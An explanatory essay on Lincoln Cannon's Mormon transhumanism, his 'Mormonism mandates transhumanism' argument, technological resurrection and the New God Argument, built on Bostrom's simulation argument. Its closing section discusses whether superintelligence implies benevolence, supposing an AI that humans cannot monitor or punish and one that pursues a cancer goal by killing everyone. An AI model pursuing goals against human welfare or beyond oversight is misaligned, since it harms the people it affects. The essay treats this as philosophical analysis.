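# Lincoln Cannon's Mormon Transhumanism and the New God Argument

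## Lincoln Cannon and the religious case for transhumanism

Lincoln Cannon is an American technologist and philosopher and the leading advocate of Mormon transhumanism. He and Joseph West formulated the New God Argument, which starts from the hope, shared by many secular futurists, that humanity will last long enough to become a superhuman civilization. Cannon and West argue that anyone who trusts in that future should also trust that our world was created by a superhuman civilization more compassionate than ours.

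Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology, ethically, to expand human abilities beyond their present limits. Transhumanists tend to be interested in much longer lives, enhanced minds, artificial intelligence and the settlement of space, and most are secular. Cannon belongs to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon denomination, and thinks that Mormons have held a version of this view since the nineteenth century without calling it transhumanism.

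Cannon earned degrees in philosophy in 1998 and business in 2003 from Brigham Young University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*. His career has been in software. In *About*, he lists WordPerfect, Novell, Symantec and the genealogy company Ancestry among his employers, along with several startups, including Thrivous, a "human enhancement" company that he founded and ran.

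The Mormon Transhumanist Association dates from 3 March 2006. Cannon (2019), in *Transfigurism*, says he was one of fourteen founders, and he served as president until March 2016. In 2015 he helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, which makes a similar case to Christians in general. The Mormon group has grown slowly, from 29 members in 2006 to 631 in 2016, according to Cannon (2017) in *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*. The association's *About Us* now gives 1,268. By comparison, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17.9 million members at the end of 2025.

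### What members affirm, and where the Church stands

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's constitution requires members to support the Transhumanist Declaration, a secular statement of ethics from the 1990s, and the association's own creed, the *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006). In the Affirmation, members call themselves disciples of Jesus Christ, and they take discipleship to mean stepping into the role of Christ and becoming "compassionate creators". They seek exaltation, the Mormon term for attaining godhood, for bodies as well as spirits and for communities as well as individuals. They believe scientific knowledge and technological power are "among the means ordained of God" for reaching it, and they accept a duty to prepare for the risks of new technology.

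Members are free to interpret these lines differently, and they do. The best independent account of the members is *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), an ethnography by the anthropologist Jon Bialecki. In *Charitable Cyborgs*, a review of the book for the Latter-day Saint magazine Wayfare, Ryan Fairchild reports that some members are open atheists who want to stay close to their families and culture, while others are firmly orthodox and see transhumanism as a way to act on their faith. Bialecki attributes what they have in common to a habit of mind more than to any doctrine. Mormons of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries speculated freely about how heaven physically works, and the association has revived the practice as the Church has grown more cautious about it.

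The association has no formal tie to the Church, which has no official position on transhumanism. Cannon (2024) says in *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church* that most Latter-day Saints react to the idea with "cautious interest", though he gives no figures. But Daniel Peterson, a Latter-day Saint scholar who helped to commission a critical review of the movement, recalls in Patheos' *What is Mormon Transhumanism?*, also without figures, finding that many intelligent members had "very deep concerns".

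### A God who became God

Joseph Smith published the Book of Mormon in 1830 and founded a church soon afterwards. A mob killed him in 1844, and Brigham Young led most of Smith's followers to Utah. Smith's theology differs from mainstream Christianity on the points a transhumanist would care about, and Cannon builds on four of them in *Mormon Transhumanism*.

In Cannon's Mormon theology, God has a body as tangible as a human one, and everything else is material too, including minds and spirits. God found himself among matter, minds and laws that already existed, and organized a world out of the chaos. He was once as we are now. Cannon summarizes this as "God became God". He holds that others became gods before, and he hopes that others will again.

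That last point leads to theosis, the doctrine that human beings should become like God, or become God. Early Christian writers taught forms of it, but the Mormon form is unusually literal. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes people as God's children in the sense that they can grow into beings of the same kind. A God who has a body and a history, and who works within laws he did not write, looks much like a very advanced natural being. Cannon finds this comparison in his scriptures, though most theists would consider it insulting.

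If God organized this world, why is there so much misery in it? Mormons answer with a story about a council in heaven before the creation. As Cannon tells it, God's children put forward two plans. One aimed at thriving, and would bring joy and terrible suffering, new angels and new demons, new gods and new devils. The other aimed at preventing suffering, and would bring "no real losses, and yet no real gains". God chose the risky plan, and war broke out in heaven. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023), an interview with the theologian Ted Peters, Cannon names the champions: Christ for the world with risk, Satan for the world without it. (He has since drawn political lessons from the story as well.)

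Cannon argues that evil is an unavoidable risk in any attempt to make new creators, as opposed to obedient creatures. His argument relies partly on the idea that matter is uncreated and God works within given laws. Such a God has to raise people to be mature and generous, whereas a God who made everything from nothing could presumably have made them that way. Cannon adds a logical limit to this physical one, drawing on a line in the Book of Mormon about the need for "opposition in all things" to argue that a world with no possible evil would have no recognizable good. These limits explain why there should be some risk of evil, but they do not explain the amount or justify every harm that results.

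Not every Latter-day Saint accepts Cannon's account. Gregory Smith, a Canadian physician, wrote the fullest critique of his theology, *What is Mormon Transhumanism? And is it Mormon?* (2018), which Peterson's colleagues had asked for. Smith objects that God presented a single plan, Satan offered an alternative, and God never had to choose between them. He may well be right about the doctrine, but the correction does little to weaken Cannon's case, because in both versions God wants a world where people can fail.

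### Religion after secularism

Cannon arrives at what he calls "postsecular religion" by defining religious terms according to their function. He sees prophecy less as foretelling events than as "forth-telling", describing a future so forcefully that people act to bring it about or avert it. Religion, in his definition, is whatever moves a community to what William James called the strenuous mood, a readiness to make hard efforts for a shared ideal. God is at the least a "posthuman projection", an image of what humans would be without their limits. Faith is practical trust under incomplete knowledge, which Cannon illustrates with James's example of a man facing a charging bull, who can either run or calculate the probability that the bull will trip.

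By these definitions, much of secular life is religious, including transhumanism. Cannon counts dietary supplements among transhumanism's sacraments and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) among its rituals. But he says that transhumanism functions as a religion only for some people and need not be one.

The definitions are broad enough that an atheist can accept most of them. If God is at least a projection of human desire, then Nietzsche was wrong to say that God is dead, but this gives a believer very little. Cannon recognizes this, and says that God may be more than a projection and that there are "moral and practical reasons" to trust that someone has already become what humans imagine. The New God Argument is meant to provide those reasons.

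### "Mormonism mandates transhumanism"

Cannon addresses that argument to secular people and has another for his fellow believers. In Cannon (2014), in *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism*, and in several later versions, he argues that nobody can be a Mormon without being a transhumanist, at least implicitly, a claim he calls controversial. The argument has four premises, and he cites several scriptures for each. The table gives one scripture per premise. The Doctrine and Covenants is a collection of revelations, most of them Joseph Smith's, and the Book of Moses is Smith's expansion of the opening of Genesis.

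| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | God commands us to use ordained means to take part in God's work | Doctrine and Covenants 58:27–28: do good without waiting for detailed commands |
| M2 | Science and technology are among those means | 1 Nephi 17:8–11: God commands Nephi to build a ship |
| M3 | God's work is to help each other attain Godhood | Moses 1:39: God's work is to bring about immortality and eternal life |
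| M4 | A glorified immortal body is essential to Godhood | Doctrine and Covenants 130:22: God's body is as tangible as a human's |
| M5 | God commands us to use science and technology in God's work | From M1 and M2 |
| M6 | God commands us to use them to help each other attain Godhood | From M3 and M5 |
| M7 | God commands us to use them to help each other attain glorified immortal bodies | From M4 and M6 |

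Cannon says that the reasoning is valid, so only the premises are open to dispute. The weak premise is that science and technology are *among* the means ordained of God. It may be true because of ships, printing presses and vaccines without implying anything about brain emulation. Gregory Smith objects that Cannon uses the premise as if it covered all technology. He points out that poison and nuclear weapons are technology, and so would be a device that controlled people's brains to stop them from sinning. Latter-day Saints would reject such a device even though God wants people not to sin.

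His second complaint is about the scriptures themselves. Nephi did build a ship, but in a later verse he insists that he did not build it "after the manner of men"; God showed him how. Another of Cannon's examples is the Liahona, the compass that guided Nephi's family. They found it already made outside a tent, and it worked only while they had faith. These stories about people accepting particular tools from God for particular jobs give little support to a general program of research.

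A member of the association who signs himself Carl also relied on the word "among" when he answered Fairchild's review in Wayfare's comments. He explained that it means technology is not sufficient without faith, hope and love. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that transhumanists worship machines, but it doesn't answer Gregory Smith's question about which technologies God ordains.

Cannon's definition gives him a better reply. Cannon (2017), in *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism*, describes transhumanism as advocacy for the *ethical* use of technology, which excludes poison. But then which uses of technology count depends entirely on what "ethical" means. A Latter-day Saint who believes that uploading minds is wrong can accept every premise, keep visiting the dentist, and count as a transhumanist. Cannon seems content with that result, since he says "implicitly", but it makes the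 mandate much less interesting as well as much easier to defend.

The last step also doesn't follow. A general could order his engineers to help take a city, which requires holding a bridge, but send the cavalry to hold it. Similarly, God could command people to use technology toward Godhood, and Godhood could require an immortal body, but God could intend to provide that body himself. Gregory Smith believes roughly this. He accepts that technology helps people toward exaltation, since airlines carry apostles and the internet carries scripture. But he says Cannon has picked the one requirement that Latter-day Saints can already consider met, because Christ's resurrection guarantees everyone else's.

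### Raising the dead

Cannon does not think that resurrection has already been accomplished, or at least not in a way that leaves people with nothing to do. In *Technological Resurrection*, he uses the title term to cover medical resuscitation, genealogy and cryonics, and, more speculatively, brain emulation and "quantum archeology", the recovery of past people from the traces they left in the physical world.

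Cannon credits the idea to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian (not an Orthodox priest, as Cannon says) who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect its ancestors through technology. The idea has deeper roots in Mormonism. Latter-day Saints research their ancestors so that living people can be baptized on behalf of the dead, and they have assembled enormous archives for this purpose. According to Harvard Divinity School, the Church claims to have records of more than 12 billion deceased people. Brigham Young taught that another person would resurrect him and that the resurrected would go on to raise others. Bialecki's *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years* ties the association's hopes for resurrection to these baptisms and archives.

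In *Resurrection is the Natural Consequence of Genealogy*, Cannon (2010) connects genealogy to resurrection through a thought experiment. One historian writes a basic account of a dead person, another improves on it, and others go on improving it indefinitely. The first two steps have been happening for thousands of years, and Cannon argues that if the third is possible, the work must end in resurrection. He grants that the time and tools this would need are speculative.

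Endless improvement need not lead to a complete portrait. Historians could keep adding true details about a medieval farmer and still fall far short of describing the whole man, because the evidence for most of what he thought and felt no longer exists. Quantum archaeology is meant to overcome this by working backward from the present state of the world. In *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, a talk on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's site, Perry doubts that anyone could reconstruct history that way. The association's *Quantum Archaeology* describes the idea as "not an established research program" but a "horizon" that depends on optimistic assumptions about information and computing.

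Even if the farmer could be reconstructed, he might be a new man with the original farmer's memories. Cannon (2011) replies by asking what would be different "to any extent that matters". He argues that we remain ourselves even though our bodies replace their parts from day to day and we lose consciousness every night. He sees no difference in kind between these changes and reconstruction, provided that restoring a person's pattern of information also restores consciousness and will. He openly assumes that nothing in a person's identity is immaterial or impossible to reproduce.

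But reconstruction may differ in kind from sleep and the slow replacement of cells, during which a living body stays in place and each day's brain gives rise to the next. The farmer's body is gone, and the only link between him and the new man is that somebody gathered enough information. The builders could also make two reconstructions from the same records. Both would have equal claims to be the farmer, but they would be two people, so matching his pattern cannot be all it takes to be him. Cannon might fall back on the phrase "to any extent that matters" and say, as some philosophers do, that strict identity is not what we should care about. The bereaved would then be promised someone exactly like their father, rather than their father himself.

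This problem is easier for traditional Latter-day Saints, who believe that a person's spirit survives death and later rejoins the body. In their view, the spirit determines who the person is, and a second copy would lack it. In *The Consolation*, his adaptation of Joseph Smith's most famous sermon, Cannon instead describes the dead as persisting as information. Information can be copied, which is useful for an engineer but makes it unclear which copy is the original person.

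Gregory Smith argues from scripture that mortals cannot copy a spirit into a computer. Cannon bases his materialism on a verse in the Doctrine and Covenants that describes all spirit as matter. The same verse describes this matter as finer than the ordinary kind and discernible only by "purer eyes." If mortals cannot detect spirit, they cannot measure it and so cannot copy it, however well they read the neurons. A Mormon transhumanist could answer that the passage promises people with purified bodies that they will see spirit, and that technology may help purify those bodies. Even if so, people would need purified bodies before they could copy a spirit.

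### Grace and tools

Peters, who co-edited the volume for which Cannon wrote *Mormon Transhumanism*, raises a more general doubt at the end of their interview. He applauds technological progress but thinks every advance is ambiguous, because the same tool can give life or cause death. He concludes that technology cannot deliver us from that ambiguity on its own, and that "only divine grace can do that".

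Cannon doesn't accept the contrast. Earlier in the interview, he urges religious people to recognize the grace of God in technology and a duty to use the means it provides ethically. He tells Latter-day Saints who say that God alone saves that salvation is a partnership, and that people who wait for God to do everything neglect their share. The Mormon Transhumanist Association applies this idea to the dead, holding that universal resurrection is Christ's gift and that human beings help deliver it, much as Latter-day Saints already do when they are baptized on behalf of their ancestors.

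This is a respectable Mormon position, and it gives believers a reason to work on longevity even if Christ has guaranteed the outcome, because doing the work makes them more like Christ. But it doesn't fully answer Peters. If tools are a form of grace, then in some sense so is a laboratory where someone engineers a plague. Cannon concedes that this kind of power is neither good nor evil in itself, and he warns that humanity will destroy itself unless its technology is "rooted in compassion". His case for optimism therefore depends on compassion growing along with power, and scriptures about ships and compasses can't show that it will.

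## The New God Argument and its claim that our world was created

The New God Argument does not rely on scripture. In *New God Argument*, Cannon dates it to 9 August 2008, when he, Joseph West and Chris Bradford presented it at the Sunstone Symposium, a Mormon conference in Salt Lake City. The Mormon Transhumanist Association had announced in *"The New God Argument" at Sunstone 2008* (2008) that most arguments for God's existence are attempts to justify traditional Christian theology, and that this one would be an attempt to justify Mormon theology. But in the transcript of the talk, Cannon and West's *The New God Argument*, West explains that the first intended audience was atheists, so the presenters confined religious language almost entirely to the titles of the argument's parts.

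The argument had six parts in 2008, and Cannon has revised it many times since. The current version, in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026), has five assumptions, two intermediate conclusions and one final conclusion.

| Step | Role | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Assumption | Humanity probably will not die out before becoming a superhuman civilization |
| Alignment | Assumption | Either we probably will die out first, or we probably will centralize power once superhuman, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are |
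| Decentralization | Assumption | Once superhuman, we probably will decentralize power |
| Compassion | Conclusion | Superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are |
| Generalized Simulation Argument | Assumption | Either we probably will die out first, or we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world |
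| Fecundity | Assumption | Once superhuman, we probably will create many such worlds |
| Creation | Conclusion | A superhuman civilization probably created our world |
| God | Final conclusion | Both the Compassion Conclusion and the Creation Conclusion hold |

The Compassion Argument and the Creation Argument both work by elimination. In each, Cannon lists three options, rules out the first with the Courage Assumption and the second with another assumption, and accepts the third. He claims to prove that people who trust in humanity's superhuman potential should also trust in something that may qualify as God. He says this does not prove that God exists.

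### Trusting that humanity will survive

The Courage Assumption does not specify when humanity would become an advanced civilization. At Sunstone, Cannon said this might take decades or eons. In *Courage Assumption*, he grants that the assumption may be false and defends it mainly on practical grounds.

If a large asteroid were going to destroy all life on Earth in five years, some people would despair and others would wait for a miracle, but Cannon thinks most would start planning how to deflect it. Some things become true only because people trust that they can and work to make them true. The materials on a dock may become a ship, and someone who hopes to be loved has a better chance if he is optimistic enough to pick up the phone. William James similarly argued that faith in a fact can help create it. The notes to the Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast interview *Ep 51* list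 James among the thinkers who brought Cannon back to belief after almost a decade of atheism.

This is a good reason to work on the asteroid. It is also some reason to expect success, since people who try tend to do better than people who don't. But in the Creation Argument, humanity's survival is evidence about where the world came from, and courage today can't change how the world began.

Suppose a patient will do better if he expects to recover, and hardly anyone recovers from his disease without a certain gene. He has a good reason to expect recovery, and if he does recover, he very probably has the gene. But his optimism is no evidence that he has it, and he shouldn't tell his children that they have probably inherited it. In Cannon's argument, humanity's superhuman future corresponds to the recovery and the creator to the gene, so a practical reason to trust in that future is not evidence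 of a creator. Cannon could reply that he is asking people to trust in a creator, not to estimate the odds of one, but then the "probably" in the Creation Conclusion no longer describes how likely a creator is.

The difference matters in a case from the Sunstone talk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that he hoped Mars probes would find no life. We see no advanced civilizations in a vast and old universe, so something may be stopping nearly every planet from producing one. If life had started on Mars as well as on Earth, then starting life would probably be easy, and the obstacle would more likely lie ahead of us. Cannon answered that people who made such a discovery would have a moral responsibility to go on trusting in humanity's survival, and should therefore trust that advanced civilizations are common. But a responsibility to trust in our survival is not evidence that other civilizations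 exist. Cannon later dropped this part of the argument as redundant, but the Creation Argument still relies on the Courage Assumption in the same way.

Many secular futurists have other grounds for the assumption. They infer from the record of technological progress that humanity will probably survive long enough to become much more advanced. Cannon and West set out to persuade exactly these people, and the Creation Argument has more force for them because it starts from something they already consider likely.

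### Bostrom's simulation argument

Cannon adapted the Creation Argument from the simulation argument of Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a detailed enough model of a human brain would be conscious. He estimates that simulating all the thoughts of everyone who has ever lived would take at most about 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. A single such computer could therefore run a million human histories every second. Bostrom calls these "ancestor simulations", and he argues that at least one of three things must be true:

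1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that mature, I the fraction of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. For every unsimulated history there are then P × I × N simulated ones on average. If all the histories contain about the same number of people,

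simulated share of people = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose only 1% of civilizations mature, 10% of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million. P × I × N is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, so the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, about 99.9%. If only one mature civilization in 10,000 ran simulations, the share would still be one half. When N is enormous, the share is close to zero only if P or I is small enough to offset it.

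Bostrom infers the chance that we are in a simulation from the share of people who are. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 80% of the population carries it and you haven't taken a test, you should think it 80% likely that you do too. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, accepts that we could be living before anyone has built the simulations, but points out that if everyone guessed this, almost everyone would be wrong.

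Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, found that the formula can fail badly without the condition about equal populations. For example, one civilization might die out after a trillion people have lived, while another matures after only a million and simulates its history 1,000 times. The formula would then put the share of people who are simulated at 99.8%, but the true share would be about 0.1%, because the simulations copy only the small civilization.

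They offer two repairs, either of which is enough. One is to assume that civilizations that never run simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. The argument would still hold at a ratio of a million to one, and a civilization of 20 billion people might have to last 100 million years without maturing to exceed that. The other is to count only people in our historical position, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one such person, however long it lasts, so if most histories are simulations, most of these people live in simulations.

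Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three options. He now gives the simulation option a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites estimates of about 20% from Bostrom and 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers. Both are below the 50% that Cannon's argument needs to exceed.

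### From three options to a creator

Cannon makes two changes to Bostrom's argument. The first is to count any means of creation. In *Generalized Simulation Argument*, Cannon (2008) applies the same reasoning to terraforming (making dead planets habitable) and "cosmoforming" (making whole universes). He consulted Bostrom, who added to his FAQ an answer about generalizing the argument. Cannon also warns creationists not to use the argument against evolution, and says people should discard any version of it that contradicts the evidence.

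Someone who doubts that computers could be conscious can therefore still use the argument, but it will be much weaker. Bostrom's result depends on the enormous N that computing makes possible, and a civilization that seeds planets may manage only a few. With ten terraformed worlds instead of a million simulations, and the other numbers unchanged, the created share falls from 99.9% to about 1%. People who accept conscious simulations can add other methods to the total without weakening the argument. *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (Cannon, 2025) extends the calculation to every feasible method, but any such calculation depends on how many worlds each method can produce.

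Cannon's second change rules out two options that Bostrom leaves open. The Courage Assumption rules out extinction, and the Fecundity Assumption rules out abstinence, the possibility that we survive but create few worlds or none. Timothy Killian, a critic of the New God Argument, objects that no one can choose among the options under Bostrom's reasoning. Cannon correctly replies that added premises can justify a choice. Bostrom shows only that at least one option holds, and he says that evidence against extinction and abstinence would make the third option more likely. Cannon's choice is therefore only as well supported as his premises.

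To support the Fecundity Assumption, Cannon and West pointed to flight simulators, World of Warcraft and research on space colonization, and said it was hard to imagine advanced civilizations uniformly choosing not to create worlds. Anyone who hopes to raise the dead through technology has a further motive to create them. However, advanced civilizations might lose interest, or think it wrong to create people who suffer as we do. Bostrom notes that moral disapproval would not be enough, because somebody would also have to enforce a ban. Civilizations might also abstain for fear that creating simulations would provoke their own simulators to shut them down. But Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, includes the reply that even if only a tiny fraction of civilizations were exceptions, most people like us could still be in simulations.

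These considerations are about civilizations in general, whereas Cannon's two premises are about us. Bostrom's abstract contributes to the confusion because, as the LessWrong post *Simulation argument errors* notes, it refers to the human species, although the formula concerns all human-level civilizations. In 2008 Cannon and West stated the Fecundity Assumption as a claim about any advanced civilization, but in version 4.0 it is only about what "we" will do.

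Bostrom says that if we actually ran our own ancestor simulations, that would be strong evidence against his first two options, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation ourselves. Our success would suggest that other civilizations succeed too, because if only one in a billion got that far, it would be an astonishing coincidence for ours to be the one.

But we haven't got that far, and a forecast about humanity is evidence about other civilizations only if the reasons behind it apply to them too. If we expect to survive because dangerous technologies are generally manageable, then other civilizations probably manage them too, but we learn nothing about them if we expect to survive because we will be unusually brave and hardworking. Cannon's practical defense of the Courage Assumption is closer to the second kind of reason, so it gives us little evidence about whether other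 civilizations survived.

### What "probably" means

Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher in the theology faculty of the University of Silesia in Poland, has checked the argument's logic step by step. In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, Wójtowicz (2025) finds it valid only if "probably" means a probability above 50%. On that reading, if we probably will create many worlds, it is false that we probably won't, so Cannon can rule out that option. But Wójtowicz cites a survey in which people's values for "probably" ranged from 45% to 85%. If 45% is enough, an event and its opposite can both be probable, and Cannon can't rule out that option. In *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, Cannon (2025) accepts the 50% reading and sees no problem in it.

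Wójtowicz examined the 2022 wording, in which the first premise was that humanity *will not* become extinct before evolving into superhumanity. In version 4.0, the premise is that humanity *probably* will not. The newer premise is more reasonable, but it creates a problem that the older wording avoided.

Suppose someone accepts Bostrom's argument and gives a 40% chance that nearly all civilizations die young, 25% that nearly all survivors abstain from creating worlds, and 35% that we live in a created world. Suppose also that humanity will do what most civilizations do. Humanity then has a 60% chance of surviving, so the Courage Assumption is true. If humanity survives, it has a 58% chance of creating many worlds (35 out of 60), so the Fecundity Assumption is true too. But the chance that anyone created our world is only 35%.

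The problem is the premise that Cannon calls the Generalized Simulation Argument. Like Bostrom's argument, it offers three options, but Bostrom's are worded in extreme terms ("almost none", "almost everyone") and Cannon's only with "probably". In the example, Bostrom's argument is sound and all three of Cannon's options are false. Cannon can still assume the premise, but he can't claim that Bostrom has established it.

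He could repair the argument by assuming that humanity has a better than even chance of *both* surviving and creating many worlds. The Creation Conclusion would then follow from Bostrom's argument, if humanity is typical. But this premise is harder to accept. Someone who thought survival 70% likely, and the creation of many worlds 70% likely given survival, would put the chance of both at 49%, just short of what the premise requires.

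Wójtowicz also objects that humanity cannot be both the ancestor of superhumanity and its creation. This objection fails because the two relations involve different civilizations. One superhuman civilization, descended from earlier humans, could have created our world, and our descendants could become another. Cannon compares these civilizations to human generations. A woman can be both a mother and a daughter, though not of the same person. The wording Wójtowicz examined made the two civilizations easy to confuse because it called both "superhumanity". The same distinction answers his complaint that the first premise already assumes God's existence, since that premise is about a future civilization, not a past creator.

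Cannon's answer implies a chain of creators that either has a first member or goes back forever. If there was a first superhuman civilization, it could have reasoned exactly as Cannon does and wrongly concluded that its world was created. This is not a contradiction, because anyone who reasons from what is true of most people accepts a small risk of being the exception.

### A compassionate creator?

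The God Conclusion joins the two intermediate conclusions with an "and": superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are, and one of them probably created our world. Together, these don't imply that our world probably has a compassionate creator.

Suppose each conclusion is 60% likely. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, 60 include a creator and 60 include compassion. The two groups could overlap in as few as 20 cases, so the chance of a compassionate creator could be as low as 20%. If the two conclusions are independent, the chance is 36%, and each conclusion would have to be about 71% likely for the combination to reach 50%.

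The chance could also be higher than 36% if compassionate civilizations are more likely to create worlds. But they might refuse to create a world with this much pain, leaving less scrupulous civilizations to do so. According to Cannon's theology, a world without the risk of suffering would also lack real gains. This would answer the objection only if most compassionate civilizations agreed.

Bostrom loosely compares simulators to gods, since they would have made the world we see, could watch everything in it and could override its physical laws. Wójtowicz observes that the word "God" appears in none of the New God Argument's premises or conclusions, and that inserting it produces odd results, such as humanity "evolving into God". A believer in theosis would not find this odd, and Cannon cites that doctrine in his defense. He also plans to make a secular case for calling the creators God,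 based on their greater creative power, ethical authority and knowledge.

The creator in the New God Argument is a civilization that needs to be only somewhat kinder than ours. It may take no interest in individual people, and it may no longer exist. When a member of the Sunstone audience asked whether an advanced civilization could go extinct, Cannon agreed that it could. A traditional Christian would say that a being who arose within nature is not God. Latter-day Saints can accept a God with a history, but they also believe in a Father who hears their prayers, and the argument does little to support that belief. Cannon told the audience that no argument could provide a relationship with God. He said this one aimed only to show that a common scientific worldview is compatible with faith in a particular kind of God, one worthy of "respect, emulation, and friendship".

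Cannon and West ended their talk with a passage from *The God Delusion* by Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and atheist. Dawkins thinks there very probably are alien civilizations with godlike abilities, but he won't call them gods because they would have evolved from something simpler. For Cannon, a God who developed from something simpler is what Joseph Smith taught. An atheist could refuse, like Dawkins, to call such beings gods and still accept every step of the New God Argument, so it is hard for Cannon to maintain that atheism may entail distrust in humanity's future.

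## The Compassion Argument: why superintelligence might be benevolent

Cannon uses the Compassion Argument to argue that the creators of our world would be kind, which the Creation Argument does not show. He says he has changed the Compassion Argument more than any other part of the New God Argument. The three options in version 4.0 are extinction, centralized power and greater compassion. Cannon calls theSecond option the Singleton Hypothesis, after the term for a single center of power that no other power can check. The Courage Assumption rules out extinction and the Decentralization Assumption rules out centralized power, which leaves greater compassion.

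### From weapons to power

In *The New God Argument Begins*, Bradford, West and Cannon (2008) presented three "charity arguments". The one that lasted compares weapons with defenses. By their dates, gunpowder came 14,000 years after the bow and arrow, and nuclear weapons less than a thousand years after gunpowder. Defenses have lagged behind. Kevlar vests only resist bullets, and nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion. They asked their audience to imagine a weapon that costs a few dollars and could destroy the planet. They argued that such a weapon would almost certainly doom people if they were no kinder than they are now, so a civilization that survives long enough to become advanced has probably become more benevolent than ours.

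Cannon (2010), in *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument*, applied this reasoning to our own past. We have survived for decades with nuclear weapons and no defense against them, and he thought this was due to benevolence, though he granted that self-interest encourages benevolence. But self-interest alone may explain our survival, since a government that expects retaliation has a reason not to attack even if it cares about no one. Luck may also explain it, since any civilization that can look back on its history has survived, however narrowly.

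Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument Version 3.1*, assumed only that our superintelligent descendants would have more destructive capacity than we do. Two months later, in version 3.2, on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he changed this to *decentralized* destructive capacity. He had recognized that destructive power in a few hands could grow enormously without making anyone more cooperative. He thought this unlikely, but it was a gap in the older argument. A dictator who owns the only planet-destroying weapon doesn't have to become kinder for his civilization to survive, whereas a weapon that costs a few dollars is dangerous because anyone could buy it.

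Four years later, Cannon broadened "destructive capacity" to "power". In *Evolution of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) calls the revisions small, but they change why anyone would cooperate. People who can destroy each other cooperate out of fear. If people hold different kinds of power, they may also cooperate because each needs what the others have.

Cannon now describes the old versions as weaker special cases of the new one, but the change is a tradeoff. The weapons argument held that any civilization that lasts must have become kinder, including one that made our world. The current premise is about what "we" will do with power. Cannon calls it more prescriptive, and it does work well as advice. But it is weaker evidence about a civilization that came before us, because our decision to share power wouldn't show that our creators had shared theirs.

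The historical evidence also fits the old version better. In *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument*, a reply to a pseudonymous Latter-day Saint blogger, Cannon (2010) explained that humanity needs to become more benevolent only "on the whole and among the empowered". As evidence that it has, he recommended a talk by the psychologist Steven Pinker on the long decline of violence. In the 2022 version, which Wójtowicz quotes, Cannon pointed to records of falling violence and growing civil liberties during a period when governments gained power. If so, people became less violent while power was becoming more centralized. Cannon could answer that those governments also divided power among courts, parliaments and voters. That may be right, but he would need evidence that this division reduced violence. Wójtowicz accepts that destructive capacity will probably grow but finds the step from there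 to compassion "hardly convincing". Cannon told the blogger that the argument's logic was valid and its premises "controversial".

### Why intelligence is not enough

Cannon emphasizes power so much because he doesn't expect intelligence to lead to kindness. He was less sure of this in 2010, when he responded to a talk by Joshua Fox. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways that intelligence might make an AI system kinder: kindness might benefit the system, a kind disposition might last, or the system might value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient, or unlikely unless someone deliberately designs for them.

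Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that Fox distinguished two kinds of benevolence in a talk. Instrumental benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may be unable to do to a superintelligence. Axiomatic benevolence is part of what a mind ultimately wants, and Fox thought most possible goals would lack it, since very few of the ways to arrange the atoms in the universe leave humans alive.

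Cannon agreed that engineers should build in benevolence rather than wait for it to emerge. But he suspected that a ruthless superintelligence would defeat itself. He asked whether it could win at chess or cure cancer if it destroyed the context that makes those goals possible. He also doubted that a mind unable to revise its goals would count as superintelligent, since people and even existing programs manage competing goals.

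Neither reply is convincing. Chess requires an opponent, but the opponent can be another computer, and a machine with the goal that nobody has cancer could achieve it by killing everyone. A mind can also keep the same final goal however much it changes its methods.

By 2015 Cannon's position was closer to Fox's. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, focuses on the qualifier "more or less". A simple mind can't have a goal too complex for it, so a normal dog can't aim to turn itself into a butterfly, though a superintelligent posthuman perhaps could. Anatomy also matters, and humans may be incapable of some goals that suit a butterfly's mind. Some goals also undermine the minds that hold them. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind that urgently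 wants to be stupid and can modify itself, and Cannon adds one that wants to annihilate its environment.

These limits exclude very little that would worry anyone. A complex mind can have simple or complex goals, so the range of possible goals widens as intelligence grows. Cannon infers that superintelligence is especially unpredictable, and he warns against assuming that its goals will be compatible with ours. The inference is a little hasty, because a wide range of possible goals makes a mind unpredictable only to people who don't know how it got its goals. Fox and Shulman's "deliberate design" would be one way to know. If engineers could reliably design a mind's goals, the default would matter less.

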